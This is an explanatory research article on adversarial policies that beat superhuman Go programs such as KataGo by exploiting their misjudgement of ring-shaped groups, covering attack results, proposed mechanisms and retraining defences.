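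In a game between a human and a KataGo-based program, the program's ring was already beyond saving at move 189, although it still had several liberties. The program resigned only 48 moves later, at move 237, after the capture.

### Win rates with and without search

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these matches.

| Victim | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
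| Defended KataGo | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Defended KataGo | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The results against the original version confirm that the ring error does not come from the rule about passing, and that search reduces the problem without solving it. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The win rate at that setting is imprecise, since 36 wins in 50 games are consistent with a true rate of about 58% to 84%. KataGo also ran 1,024 search threads in parallel in those games, which tends to make each visit slightly less effective.

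Search also affected which errors the adversary learned to exploit. Partway through training, it mostly attacked large groups with few liberties, most of which were not rings. This worked against the policy head alone but almost never against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The adversary then switched to attacking rings, and late in training it learned to set longer traps, which are harder for search to detect because more moves separate the mistake from the capture. The ring error may therefore be the part of a wider weakness with large groups that search corrects least.

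Training the cyclic-adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because games against a victim that searches deeply are slow to generate. An earlier copy of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the defended version of KataGo with 4,096 visits.

These win rates set a minimum on KataGo's exploitability, which is how much better the best possible opponent would do against it than perfect play guarantees. White's bonus in these games was 6.5 points, so there were no draws and one colour must win with perfect play. Two perfect players who swapped colours would therefore each win half their games. If the adversary plays both colours equally often, then

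exploitability ≥ adversary's win rate − 50%

At 95.7%, the defended KataGo's exploitability is at least 45.7 percentage points out of a possible 50, apart from sampling error.

A failed search for an attack does not put an upper limit on how vulnerable a program is. In the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers recalls that the team considered cancelling the run against the defended version of KataGo because it seemed to be making no progress. They left it running because they had idle processors. The adversary began to win a few days later, so KataGo would have looked robust if they had stopped the run.

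The adversary's losses are weak evidence that KataGo detected the danger. The expert examined ten of them, and in every one the adversary had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but didn't. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement, usually with moves it might have played anyway to finish off a won game.

### Evidence for a general error

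An adversary can win by memorising one sequence of moves that happens to confuse its victim, but that sequence should stop working when the opponent or the position changes. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, tested for this by studying the adversary's games and then playing without computer help.

According to the project's page *Human games*, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on KGS. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring but lost on points. Pelrine also won after giving the program a handicap of nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits each, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

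(Handicaps also matter for interpreting a more famous human victory. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone handicap in Shin's favour. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) adds that in the deciding game Shin had five hours to think while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. The report describes that game as mainly a contest over territory, and nothing in it suggests a ring attack.)

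In Pelrine's method, the player places a group for the program to surround, surrounds the resulting ring, and makes the capture certain before the program defends. The program, the starting position and the details varied from game to game, but in all of these games the program failed to protect a large ring. This fits the adversary's results on smaller boards, where it built rings and won only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

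Other people have since used ring attacks against several strong programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt as vulnerable. The adversary itself did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Because the best humans almost never beat these programs, even these few wins are notable.

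These programs may judge rings no better than KataGo does, despite the adversary's low win rates against them. An experienced player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* argues that they misjudge the same final positions but choose differently among moves that all seem to win easily. The adversary had learned KataGo's habits, so it left weaknesses that KataGo would not exploit. Another program could exploit one by accident, without detecting the threat. Human attackers generally fix such weaknesses once they have a winning position. The player's argument is based on watching games rather than on a controlled test, but it explains why a human could use the attack against other programs so much more successfully than the adversary that discovered it.

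Together, these results are good evidence that the programs fail to apply the concept "the opponent can capture this group" to a whole class of positions. In terms of the four claims about concepts, the correct answer is not decisive for rings. It may still be decodable, because a Go network could compute a ring's true status without using it, much as Leela Chess Zero discards correct moves in its forgotten puzzles.

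The wins also don't show which internal quantity is wrong, because a typical game combines a ring, a very large group, "dead" stones inside it and a strange opening, any of which might contribute. One proposed cause is a way of counting liberties that *Go has been un-solved* estimates would work in more than 99.9% of cases. Testing that idea requires changing one feature at a time and looking inside the network.

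### Adding meaningless stones

Lan and colleagues searched for errors by altering positions instead of training an opponent. They added either one stone or one stone of each colour to positions from recorded games, in places where the stones should make no difference. They checked this using KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner. An added stone counted as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimated winning chance by no more than 10 percentage points. The examiner's estimates for the original and altered positions also had to be within 10 points of each other.

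They looked for two kinds of failure. In a value error, the tested program's evaluation was within 15 points of the examiner's on the original position but at least 50 points away on the altered one. In a move error, the program chose a good move in the original position but a move that lost at least 50 points in the altered one.

The table shows the share of 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games in which researchers found at least one such failure by KataGo after adding one or two stones.

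| Visits per move | Value error found | Move error found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

(The paper's abstract gives 58% as the rate for losing moves, but in its results that is the rate for value errors.)

Three amateur players checked 100 examples from all the experiments. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples. They could confirm all of the tested program's bad moves when it had played without search, but only 70% when it had used search.

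Wang and colleagues object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's input includes the recent moves, so an altered position makes it look as if KataGo has just played a pointless move. An attacker who could dictate KataGo's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not steer a program into the positions they found. The cyclic-adversary does steer KataGo into positions it misplays, using only its own legal moves.

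The move history explains some of the failures. Lan and colleagues found that the policy head relies heavily on the last move. When they averaged its output over two orderings of the recent moves, the success rate of one-stone attacks on its choice of move fell from 84% to 58%, and that of two-stone attacks fell from 100% to 89%. A position that no opponent could bring about is still a fair test of whether a network's concept is general, as long as the position is legal and the correct answer is known.

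The labels are a more serious weakness. They come from KataGo with more search, so the method can miss errors that KataGo still makes with the extra search. Lan and colleagues reduce this risk by making the longer search also consider its best move from the original position. But KataGo evaluates rings wrongly even with far more than 800 visits, so the method could easily have accepted a wrong evaluation of a doomed ring. The cyclic-adversary's captures don't depend on any program's evaluation, because the rules of Go determine whether a ring has been captured.

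Neither kind of search measures how common an error is. In Lan and colleagues' study, each game had about 600,000 altered positions on average, and the search succeeded if it found one failure among them. It could therefore succeed in 100% of games even if each game had very few failures. The cyclic-adversary's 95.7% also measures how reliably it can cause a fatal mistake, not how often KataGo would make one against an ordinary opponent. Wang and colleagues describe rings as very uncommon in normal play. To estimate how often the error occurs, researchers would need to collect rings from ordinary games, work out which ones the opponent could capture, and compare the answers with KataGo's estimates.

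## Why the networks misjudge ring-shaped groups

Wang and colleagues compared boards that differ by only one or two stones to find out which feature of a ring attack misleads KataGo. Their results, and similar tests by KataGo's creator, David Wu, are strong evidence that the closed ring itself is responsible. The reason is less certain. Wu suggests that partial counts travel round the ring and add the same liberties more than once, but nobody seems to have observed such a count inside a network.

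### Boards that differ by one or two stones

Wang and colleagues built three pairs of boards, each with a complete ring on one board and a broken or incomplete ring on the other. They added a fourth pair as a control. They then compared the network's internal activity (last column of the table).

| Pair | What changes | Large group | Difference at layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two neighbouring stones swap colours, which breaks the ring | Dead on both boards | Clear |
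| From a game between a team member and KataGo | One stone changes colour, which breaks the ring | Dead on both boards | Clear |
| Based on a game between the adversary and KataGo | One stone moves by one point, which leaves a gap in the ring | Alive on both boards | Fainter |
| Control, from the same game | The latest stone moves, but the ring is already broken | Same status on both boards | Nothing unusual |

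In the first two pairs, the change does not affect any stone's liberties, which groups live or the best next moves. The score stays the same in the first pair and changes by at most one point in the second, too little to affect the winner. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards of each pair very differently. Wang and colleagues call the difference dramatic but give no win probabilities. Since the large group is dead on both boards, a network that evaluated it by whether the opponent can capture it would give both boards almost the same value.

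Breaking the ring must not change the group's status, because a ring can help a group to live. In a "false" eye, the surrounding stones are not all directly connected, so the opponent can threaten some of them and force the owner to fill the eye. If a ring connects those stones the long way round, the threat no longer works and the eye counts as real. Go players call a group that lives this way a two-headed dragon. Breaking its ring could kill it, and a change in the network's evaluation would then be correct.

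The trapped stones inside the ring might also have caused the error. To test this, Wu edited many positions with a crosscut so that the ring no longer closed but the inner stones remained surrounded. In a crosscut, each colour has two stones on opposite corners of a two-by-two square, and neither pair is connected. The misjudgement went away after these edits. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group.

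Wu also ran three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, on test positions by hand, and all three badly misjudged rings. This is evidence that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo share KataGo's error, even though the adversary trained against KataGo rarely beat them.

### Two channels at layer 26

The version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, with 256 channels for each point on the board. The team ran the network without search on both boards of a pair and subtracted one board's activity from the other's. The activity was fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed across the entire board, most clearly those labelled M4 and K15 in the team's plots.

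The team then kept the board the same and compared nine successive versions of KataGo, the last two of which had trained on positions with rings. Comparing individual channels makes sense because each version continues the training of the one before. On the board from the real game, the attacked version and the most recent one differed most visibly in the same channels at layer 26 that breaking the ring had changed, and retraining had changed them in much the same way.

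The control pair shows that moving a stone is not enough by itself to produce the effect. Wang and colleagues say that the channels at layer 26 seem to be the most strongly affected but may not be the root cause, because the retrained versions already differed from the attacked one in earlier layers. The difference was small up to about layer 11, and became pronounced around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22.

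The two channels may also track which player is ahead, since they change over the whole board, not only along the ring, and their sign depends on whose turn it is. Such a signal would change if an earlier layer overrated the ring, even if the signal itself had nothing to do with rings. The control pair can't rule this out, because the change there has no effect on the game and presumably little on the evaluation. A better control would use two boards without a ring, on which a small change kills a large group. If M4 and K15 responded to that too, they would be reflecting the network's evaluation of who is ahead.

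The third pair is also hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggest that its effect is weaker because the group is alive with or without the ring. But this pair also breaks the ring with a gap instead of the enemy stone used in the first two. They found elsewhere that KataGo can misjudge a ring with one stone missing, so the network may treat both boards as having a ring.

The team compared activity in all of these cases but didn't change it. Copying the activity at M4 and K15 from the broken-ring board into a run on the complete ring would show whether the value estimate depends on it. Even if this corrected the estimate, the mistake could have started in an earlier layer. Repeating the experiment at earlier layers, one part of the ring at a time, would help to find where it started.

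### A count that goes round the ring

Wu's explanation starts from how these networks move information. In a convolutional network, each layer computes a point's new activity from the three-by-three square around it, so information travels one point per layer. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. (KataGo also has layers that summarise the whole board, but such a summary doesn't directly show which stones belong to the same group.)

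No single point can see a long group, so a natural method is for its stones to pass along partial totals. Each stone takes the number of liberties reported from one side, adds its own, and passes the result to the other side. Suppose five stones stand in a row, A to E from west to east, with enemy stones everywhere around them except for one liberty next to A and one next to D. Once the messages have reached both ends, each stone has this information:

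| Stone | Reported from the west | Own liberties | Reported from the east | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every stone ends up with the correct count. The method also works on a group with branches, if each stone sends each neighbour its own liberties plus everything it received from its *other* neighbours. Two stones that touch the same liberty need a correction, but they are close enough together for one or two layers to make it. The count is correct because every branch ends at a stone that receives nothing from further out.

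A ring has no end. Let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties next to stone i, and mᵢ(t) the total that stone i passes clockwise after t layers. Then

mᵢ(t) = ℓᵢ + mᵢ₋₁(t − 1)

where stone i − 1 is the previous stone in the ring, and all totals start at zero. Take a ring of 20 stones, the outline of a six-by-six square, with two liberties in all. After 20 layers, the message has collected every stone's liberties once and reads 2. But it arrives back where it began and carries on, so after 40 layers it reads 4. The anticlockwise message does the same, and a stone that adds the two directions together will have counted nearly everything twice after a single circuit. One enemy stone in the ring stops both messages and makes the count correct again, which is what the minimal pairs would lead one to expect.

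Stopping the messages earlier wouldn't solve the problem, because a network that passes them far enough to count a long chain's liberties will also pass them more than once round a short ring. To avoid recounting, the messages would need to record where each liberty came from or which part of the ring they had covered. Wu expects this to take up more of the network and to be harder to learn. Small rings, such as the stones around a single-point eye, should cause no trouble because a few layers can take in the whole shape and the training data contains huge numbers of them.

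Large rings are rare. Wu estimates that large rings whose group is not already safe for other reasons occur in under 0.1% of games, and recalls that a notable case appears in top professional play only every few years. In a post that luigi quotes in the Go forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu adds that the group is often alive even when the simple method miscounts. In those cases, training does not penalize the network for the miscount.

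Wu puts the probability that this account is broadly right at over 70%, meaning that convolution and a shortage of examples together produce the error, even if the details of the count are wrong. The minimal pairs support the claim that closed rings matter, but other mechanisms could also respond to rings. For example, a network might have learned that a large group with connections on every side is safe.

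### Liberties or eyes

The two-liberty example can't be exactly what happens in KataGo, because its input already includes Wu's markers for liberty counts up to three. According to Wang and colleagues, these markers also reduce an older problem in which Go programs failed to detect that the opponent was about to capture a large group.

The markers make it more puzzling that KataGo's estimate often collapses only one move before it loses the ring. At KataGo's previous turn, the ring must normally have had only two or three liberties, so the input contained the correct number, yet the estimate was still high. Overcounting eyes could explain this more easily than overcounting liberties, because a group with only two liberties is safe if each of them is an eye.

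Wu later recommended that researchers look at eyes first, having seen the same misjudgement with eyes as with liberties. The advantages of eyes are that a network only needs to count them up to two, and that a group with two eyes is alive almost regardless of what surrounds it. If a ring has one eye and the network counts it twice, it evaluates a capturable group as safe. Counting five liberties as ten has a less predictable effect, because the number of liberties a group needs depends on its neighbours.

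A network may represent something other than literal liberties. Wu expects it to track something closer to what strong players call fighting liberties, the number of moves the opponent would actually need to capture a group. A group with two liberties can take three moves to capture if the opponent must make a protective move before filling one of them. A probe for literal liberties could therefore give the right number on every ring while the quantity the value head uses is wrong.

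Whatever information the network passes from stone to stone must also cross gaps. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) describe an adversary whose victims form rings containing bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point space between the pairs. The opponent can't separate the pairs, because if they play on one of the two empty points, the defender connects at the other. A count that moved only between touching stones would stop at the joint. The network would have to treat a guaranteed connection like a solid one, which is sensible for judging ordinary groups but makes the rule harder to state and test.

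A circulating count also cannot explain how the original adversary, earlier in its training, captured large groups that had no ring. The same rough method of judging large groups might explain those captures.

### The same weakness without convolution

If convolution is the problem, a network without it should do better. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition. It divides the board into patches of two by two points, and attention lets each patch use information from every other patch within one layer. They kept KataGo's inputs and output heads and replaced the convolutional layers between them with 16 transformer layers. The network learned only from games played by transformers, so it couldn't inherit mistakes from a convolutional program's games.

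The team estimates that the vision transformer plays at about the level of the best humans when it uses 32,768 visits per move. It won two of three games against professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website. It still loses to ring attacks. The original adversary, trained only against convolutional versions of KataGo, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring attack.

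Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution isn't the cause. Their result shows that a network can have the weakness without convolution, but not that transformers and convolutional networks fail in the same way. Attention can connect distant points directly, but whether two distant stones belong to the same group still depends on the stones between them. A transformer could learn to follow those connections step by step, and then go round a ring as Wu describes. Or it might have a different shortcut that happens to fail on the same shapes.

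The team trained a small convolutional network with the same settings as the transformer. It was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so that adversary hadn't found a fault peculiar to transformers. This gives some support to the idea that both kinds of network make the same error. In both networks, the weakness appeared early in training and showed no sign of decreasing. The convolutional network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength, which the team takes as a hint that transformers may be slightly more robust.

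The transformer misjudges rings even on small boards, where groups are smaller. This suggests that the problem isn't only that 16 layers are too few to work out the shape of a large group. Its adversary beat it on 13-by-13 boards, and Tseng and colleagues built an 11-by-11 position with a ring that it misjudged even with 512 visits. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

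The researchers had earlier tried convolutional networks in which each layer covers a larger area of the board. This didn't reduce the weakness, but those networks had trained on KataGo's old games and might have learned its mistakes from them.

Wu wrote before the test that a transformer might or might not be immune. The result weakens the part of Wu's explanation that concerns convolution, but not the part that concerns the shortage of examples. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, because a program that always faces an opponent with the same habits may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

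### Mixed networks trained on human games

Self-play doesn't seem to be necessary either. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* compares two ten-block networks for full-size Go, both trained on a million games between strong human players. One is entirely convolutional, and the other, ResTNet, has seven convolutional blocks with three transformer blocks placed among them.

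The tests used 24 games in which the adversary had built a ring against KataGo. For the first row of the table, each network predicted who would own the ring's points at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. For the second row, each network played the adversary 30 times per game, starting from positions where the ring was already in place.

| Test | Convolution only | Mixed |
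|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on rings | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Successful attacks by the adversary | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladder outcomes predicted by a probe | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The convolutional network misjudged most of the rings even though it never trained on self-play games. This suggests that the rarity of rings matters more than who plays the training games. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the network is much smaller and weaker than KataGo and may fail for additional reasons.

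Its size also bears on Wu's explanation. Each of its blocks contains two convolutions, so information can travel only about 20 points, which is enough to go round the 20-stone ring in the example about once, but not twice. The network could still count most liberties twice by adding the counts from the two directions, but it shouldn't be able to do so on a ring of more than 40 stones. If such a network misjudged very long rings just as badly, double counting would be an unlikely reason.

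The mixed network does much better, but its error of 1.07 shows that it still hasn't fully learned to judge rings. The right answer is always −1 or +1, so a network that output 0 everywhere would have an error of 1. An average of 1.07 could also come from a network that is confidently right about 73% of the time and confidently wrong the rest, because each confident mistake has an error of 4. That would fit the 23.91% rate of successful attacks.

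The attack rates probably understate the mixed network's weakness, because the adversary had trained against KataGo rather than ResTNet. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked fairly safe until the adversary trained against it. The attack rates' stated margins of about three percentage points may also be too narrow, because the 720 games started from only 24 positions.

The ladder test helps show what the transformer blocks contribute. The study froze each network and trained a small additional output to predict whether a fleeing group would escape, using about 1.6 million ladders from human games. Half the groups escaped. The test counted uncertain answers as wrong, so a network that scored 59% may have had useful information in some of the cases it missed, but not enough for a confident answer.

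A ladder depends on distant stones but has no ring for a count to circulate around. The mixed network improved on ladders too, so its better results on rings may come from handling distant information better in general. These results don't show that the convolutional network had a circulating count, or that the transformer blocks stopped one.

### The count nobody has measured

No published probe or circuit analysis appears to have found the circulating count. The closest work is *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, which studies how Leela Zero reads ladders. In the discussion where Wu proposed the explanation, a researcher who had studied Leela Zero's policy network wrote that a group looking at a problem related to liberty counting "didn't get very far". The researcher also thought it probably wouldn't be hard to get a rough idea of why the ring attack works.

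Researchers could test Wu's explanation by building rings of different lengths, each with one eye, and making a second version of each in which a single enemy stone breaks the ring without changing whether the group can live. A probe fitted to ordinary groups could then estimate the network's eye count at each layer. If Wu is right, the count should settle at one for the broken rings but keep rising past one for the complete rings. The rise past one should begin at a later layer in longer rings, because the message takes longer to travel around them.

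A rising count would also need to affect the evaluation. If it does, replacing the activity at one point of the ring with activity from the broken-ring board should interrupt the messages and lower the network's estimate of the group's safety. Replacing activity at a point away from the ring should have much less effect. If correcting the count left the estimate high, the value head's output would depend on something else.

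Repeating the experiment on a transformer could show whether both kinds of network make the same mistake. Attention can carry information more than one point per layer, so a transformer's count might rise without any clear relation to the ring's length, or there might be no such count. KataGo's latest major release supports transformers, so researchers could run this test on a stronger program than the one Tseng and colleagues had to train themselves.

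## Whether retraining on the failures teaches the concept

Training a network on positions it misjudges may teach it the missing concept, or it may only correct its answers on similar positions. Researchers can look for the difference by attacking the retrained network again. If the network has learned to tell whether the opponent can capture a ring of stones, it should also judge rings of other sizes and shapes correctly. If it has learned to handle only the kinds of ring in the training examples, an adversary should be able to win again by changing the ring slightly.

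If a new variant wins reliably, the network's judgement of rings is still not general, but that result doesn't show how many other variants the network now handles. If an adversary finds no such variant, the network may have learned the concept, or the adversary may have needed more training.

### KataGo's own retraining

KataGo began training on rings in December 2022. According to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08% of its self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. As online players found other rings that KataGo misjudged, the set of positions grew, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. Such rings are so rare in ordinary games that even 0.08% is a large addition.

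Starting games from a position with a ring can also correct the training labels, which are wrong when neither side finds the way to capture a doomed ring. If a game starts close enough to the capture for the search to find it, the game ends with the right result.

Wang and colleagues found that the original adversary won none of 400 games against a retrained network using 600 visits per move, so its true win rate was probably below 1%. But after further training against a KataGo network from May 2023, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked two later networks. The table gives the adversaries' win rates and the total computation used to train each adversary, including the earlier versions it was built from. A GPU-day is one day of computation on a single V100 graphics card.

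| KataGo network | Adversary | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | Original | 97% | – | 2,223 |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 47% | – | 3,378 |
| December 2023 | "Continuous" | 65% | 27% | 4,476 |
| May 2024 | "Big" | 75% | 56% | 3,671 |

In February 2024, between the last two networks, Wu added positions from the attacks on the December network to the training set. This cut the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it further against the May 2024 network. The extra training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network, and the adversary was still improving when they stopped. Its main change was to get KataGo to build a bigger, longer ring.

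This big adversary also won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore existed before the February update, and training on the continuous adversary's rings hadn't removed it. The adversary had trained specifically against the later network, so its higher win rate there, 56%, isn't evidence that the update made KataGo worse.

The retrained networks are also harder for people to beat. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes games in which Pelrine, the team's Go expert, copied both attacks against the December 2023 network. The continuous attack worked at 512 visits only after more than 20 failed attempts, and the big attack worked at 4,096 visits after two.

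In one of these games, KataGo seems to have detected part of the danger. Pelrine threatened to cut off the tail of the ring with a move that also filled one of the ring's liberties. Connecting the tail would have doomed the whole ring, and KataGo did not connect it. But it then missed its last chance to save the rest by capturing some of the stones inside. Pelrine's team suspects that the attack works best when the decisive threat seems aimed at something else.

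### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether KataGo had weaknesses unrelated to rings. They trained another adversary, starting from an early version of the original one that had not yet learned to attack rings, which left it freer to find a new strategy. It won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and the team estimates that this network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

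The attack depends on positional superko, a rule that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position on the board. It works as follows:

1. KataGo needlessly places a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary can now capture both.
2. The adversary captures the two stones by playing one.
3. KataGo would like to capture that stone in return. This would put a single KataGo stone back where the first one stood and restore the board as it was before step 1, so the rule forbids it.
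4. The adversary uses the delay to complete a second eye, which saves a group that should have died.

In one game on the project's website, KataGo began offering such gifts at move 206, when they were still harmless. A gift at move 344 revived one dead group, and another at move 366 lost KataGo the game.

KataGo's input marks moves that superko forbids, but in this sequence the forbidden move arises only after the adversary has captured the two stones, so the network has to predict the rule's effect to avoid the mistake. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stay the same when the stones are left in place and only the version of the superko rule changes. Wu adds that similar shapes are common in real games and usually harmless, because the moves come in a different order and the rule does not apply. Ignoring the rule is therefore a shortcut that works in nearly every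 position.

The ring training didn't cause this error either. Tseng and colleagues report that Wu found older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the gift attack. After Wu added such positions to the training set, the gift adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. However, the study didn't use an adversary to search for a new version of the gift against that network, so the network may have learned how superko affects captures, or only to avoid this particular shape.

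### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's retraining used few ring games and relied on people to choose the starting positions. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive method. They began with the June 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, they trained the defender until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary, 225 times KataGo's initial share of ring games. The rest were ordinary self-play games, to preserve its general strength.

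Every defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. Defenders also generally beat all earlier adversaries, probably because games from every previous round remained in their training data. But they rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though these adversaries play Go badly.

Part of the improvement came from search. In the ninth round, the defender won about 97% of games against the eighth adversary at 300 search visits, but at 8 visits its win rate rose only from 49% to 74%. The network itself still made many mistakes against a kind of attack it had trained against directly.

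After the ninth defence, the team trained one more adversary. It won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training took 26% as much computation as the defender's, but that figure counts the original adversary and all nine rounds of attack. The final round took 1,005 GPU-days, or about 3.6% of the defender's total. (That total, in turn, includes the original KataGo network and the adversaries from earlier rounds.)

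Someone attacking the finished defender would not normally have its earlier versions to practise on, so the team trained two other adversaries against the final defender alone. These adversaries won 81% and 91% of games when the defender used 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% when it used 4,096. The nine rounds therefore gave substantial protection against new adversaries when the defender searched deeply.

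The protection may be weaker than those last figures suggest, because an adversary's training can stall. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the defenders they trained on, but the final adversary beat all three of those defenders, so the defenders had weaknesses that the earlier adversaries hadn't learned to exploit.

The defence also weakened ordinary play somewhat. The original network won 66% of its games against the final defender when both used 4,096 visits, though the team estimates that the defender is still far stronger than any human.

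### How the ring attacks differ

All the adversaries from the nine rounds attack rings, and so do the two trained separately. Their attacks differ most clearly in the stones inside the ring.

| Adversary | Distinctive features |
|---|---|
| Round 1 | A small living group inside a ring that has an eye |
| Round 2 | A very large group inside |
| Rounds 4 to 6 | A small group inside, which began at the edge of the adversary's own territory |
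| Rounds 7 and 8 | An inside group with one to three kos (places where the players can take turns capturing a single stone) |
| Round 9 | Four stones in a diamond, surrounded by a square |
| First separate adversary | A long ring held together by bamboo joints, with many attacking stones open to capture |
| Second separate adversary | An inside group like the original adversary's, after several passes at the start of the game |

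A human player can often use the same defence against different versions of the attack. Against the round 9 and big attacks, KataGo could save its ring by capturing the stones inside, which have few liberties and cannot escape, before the adversary captures the ring. Against the attack with bamboo joints, KataGo fills its own last liberty to keep a joint connected when it could capture one of the many exposed stones. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game in which this mistake let the adversary capture the whole ring on the next move.

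Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time, and that a person who knew how to beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all. They base this on an analysis of the games and give no measured success rate for human defenders, but the required moves are simple. The attacks are much more alike to a person who sees that the stones inside the ring can be captured than to a network trained on particular kinds of ring.

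### A missing concept or too many kinds of fight

Tseng and colleagues conclude that what the defenders learned does "not appear to generalize smoothly" between variants. They base this on how the defenders played, which shows that the defenders generalize poorly but not what the networks represent internally. For example, a defender could detect every ring correctly and still misjudge who wins the fight around it.

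Wu puts less weight on which variant an adversary uses. A ring can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, and may have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. Each group has its own number of liberties, and the fight may involve kos or other groups. These features combine into an enormous number of situations. An adversary gains nothing by exploring further once it finds one that wins, so which of the remaining errors it exploits is somewhat arbitrary.

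Wu also thinks the networks generalize too little, because they play many ordinary capturing races in training but do not transfer enough of what they learn to rings. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*, an interview posted by the end of March 2026, he says that people can often understand the key idea after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of many separate cases. On this account, retraining gradually covers more cases without teaching the general rule.

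The number of possible fights cannot explain every failure by itself, because the adversaries win in positions where a simple capture would save the ring. A network that understood rings would still make mistakes in complicated capturing races, as professionals do, but it should handle the simple positions first.

Win rates can also understate how much the networks have learned, because each adversary searches for its opponent's remaining errors. If retraining corrected 99% of the kinds of ring that a network used to misjudge, an adversary that could reliably steer the game into the other 1% would still win most of its games. The continuous adversary may be an example, since it creates nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining left it fewer rings to exploit.

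The amount of computation the attacks needed supports the same conclusion. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the study, notes that the new attacks required more computation than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The continuous adversary needed about twice the original adversary's total and still won fewer games at 4,096 visits. At low visit counts, however, the final defender was easier to attack than this suggests. The adversary that used bamboo joints won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary learned to beat an undefended KataGo.

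A retrained network could be harder to attack because it has learned part of the concept or because it has learned separate responses to the easiest attacks.

A fixed set of positions would separate these explanations better than another contest. Researchers could build rings of many kinds, leave some kinds out of the retraining, and pair each ring with a broken version in which the group has the same status. If the retrained network judged the broken versions correctly but not the complete ones, it would still be misjudging the ring shape itself. Similar error rates on both would suggest instead that the fights were hard to read.

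### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. Wu attributes this to the added examples but considers the underlying problem unsolved, because a large enough ring combined with some other features will still cause a failure. Wu gives no error rates, and the positions KataGo used to get wrong are likely to resemble those it has since trained on. Wu's statement is therefore good evidence that the retraining worked on known failures, but weaker evidence that it works on new ones.

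KataGo has since changed its network design. On July 29, 2026, the project announced support for transformers on its training site, describing them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. It uploaded the first ones to the main training run on August 25. By mid-November its highest-rated network was a transformer, although the developers had said in September that training problems were probably holding the transformers back.

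There appear to be no published results on how these transformers evaluate rings, and no published attack by a newly trained adversary on any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. The earlier vision transformer is a poor guide to what such tests would find, because Tseng and colleagues trained it without KataGo's special starting positions, which have included examples of rings in the main run since 2022. If the new transformers still lost to variants outside those examples, they would have the same problem as the retrained convolutional networks.
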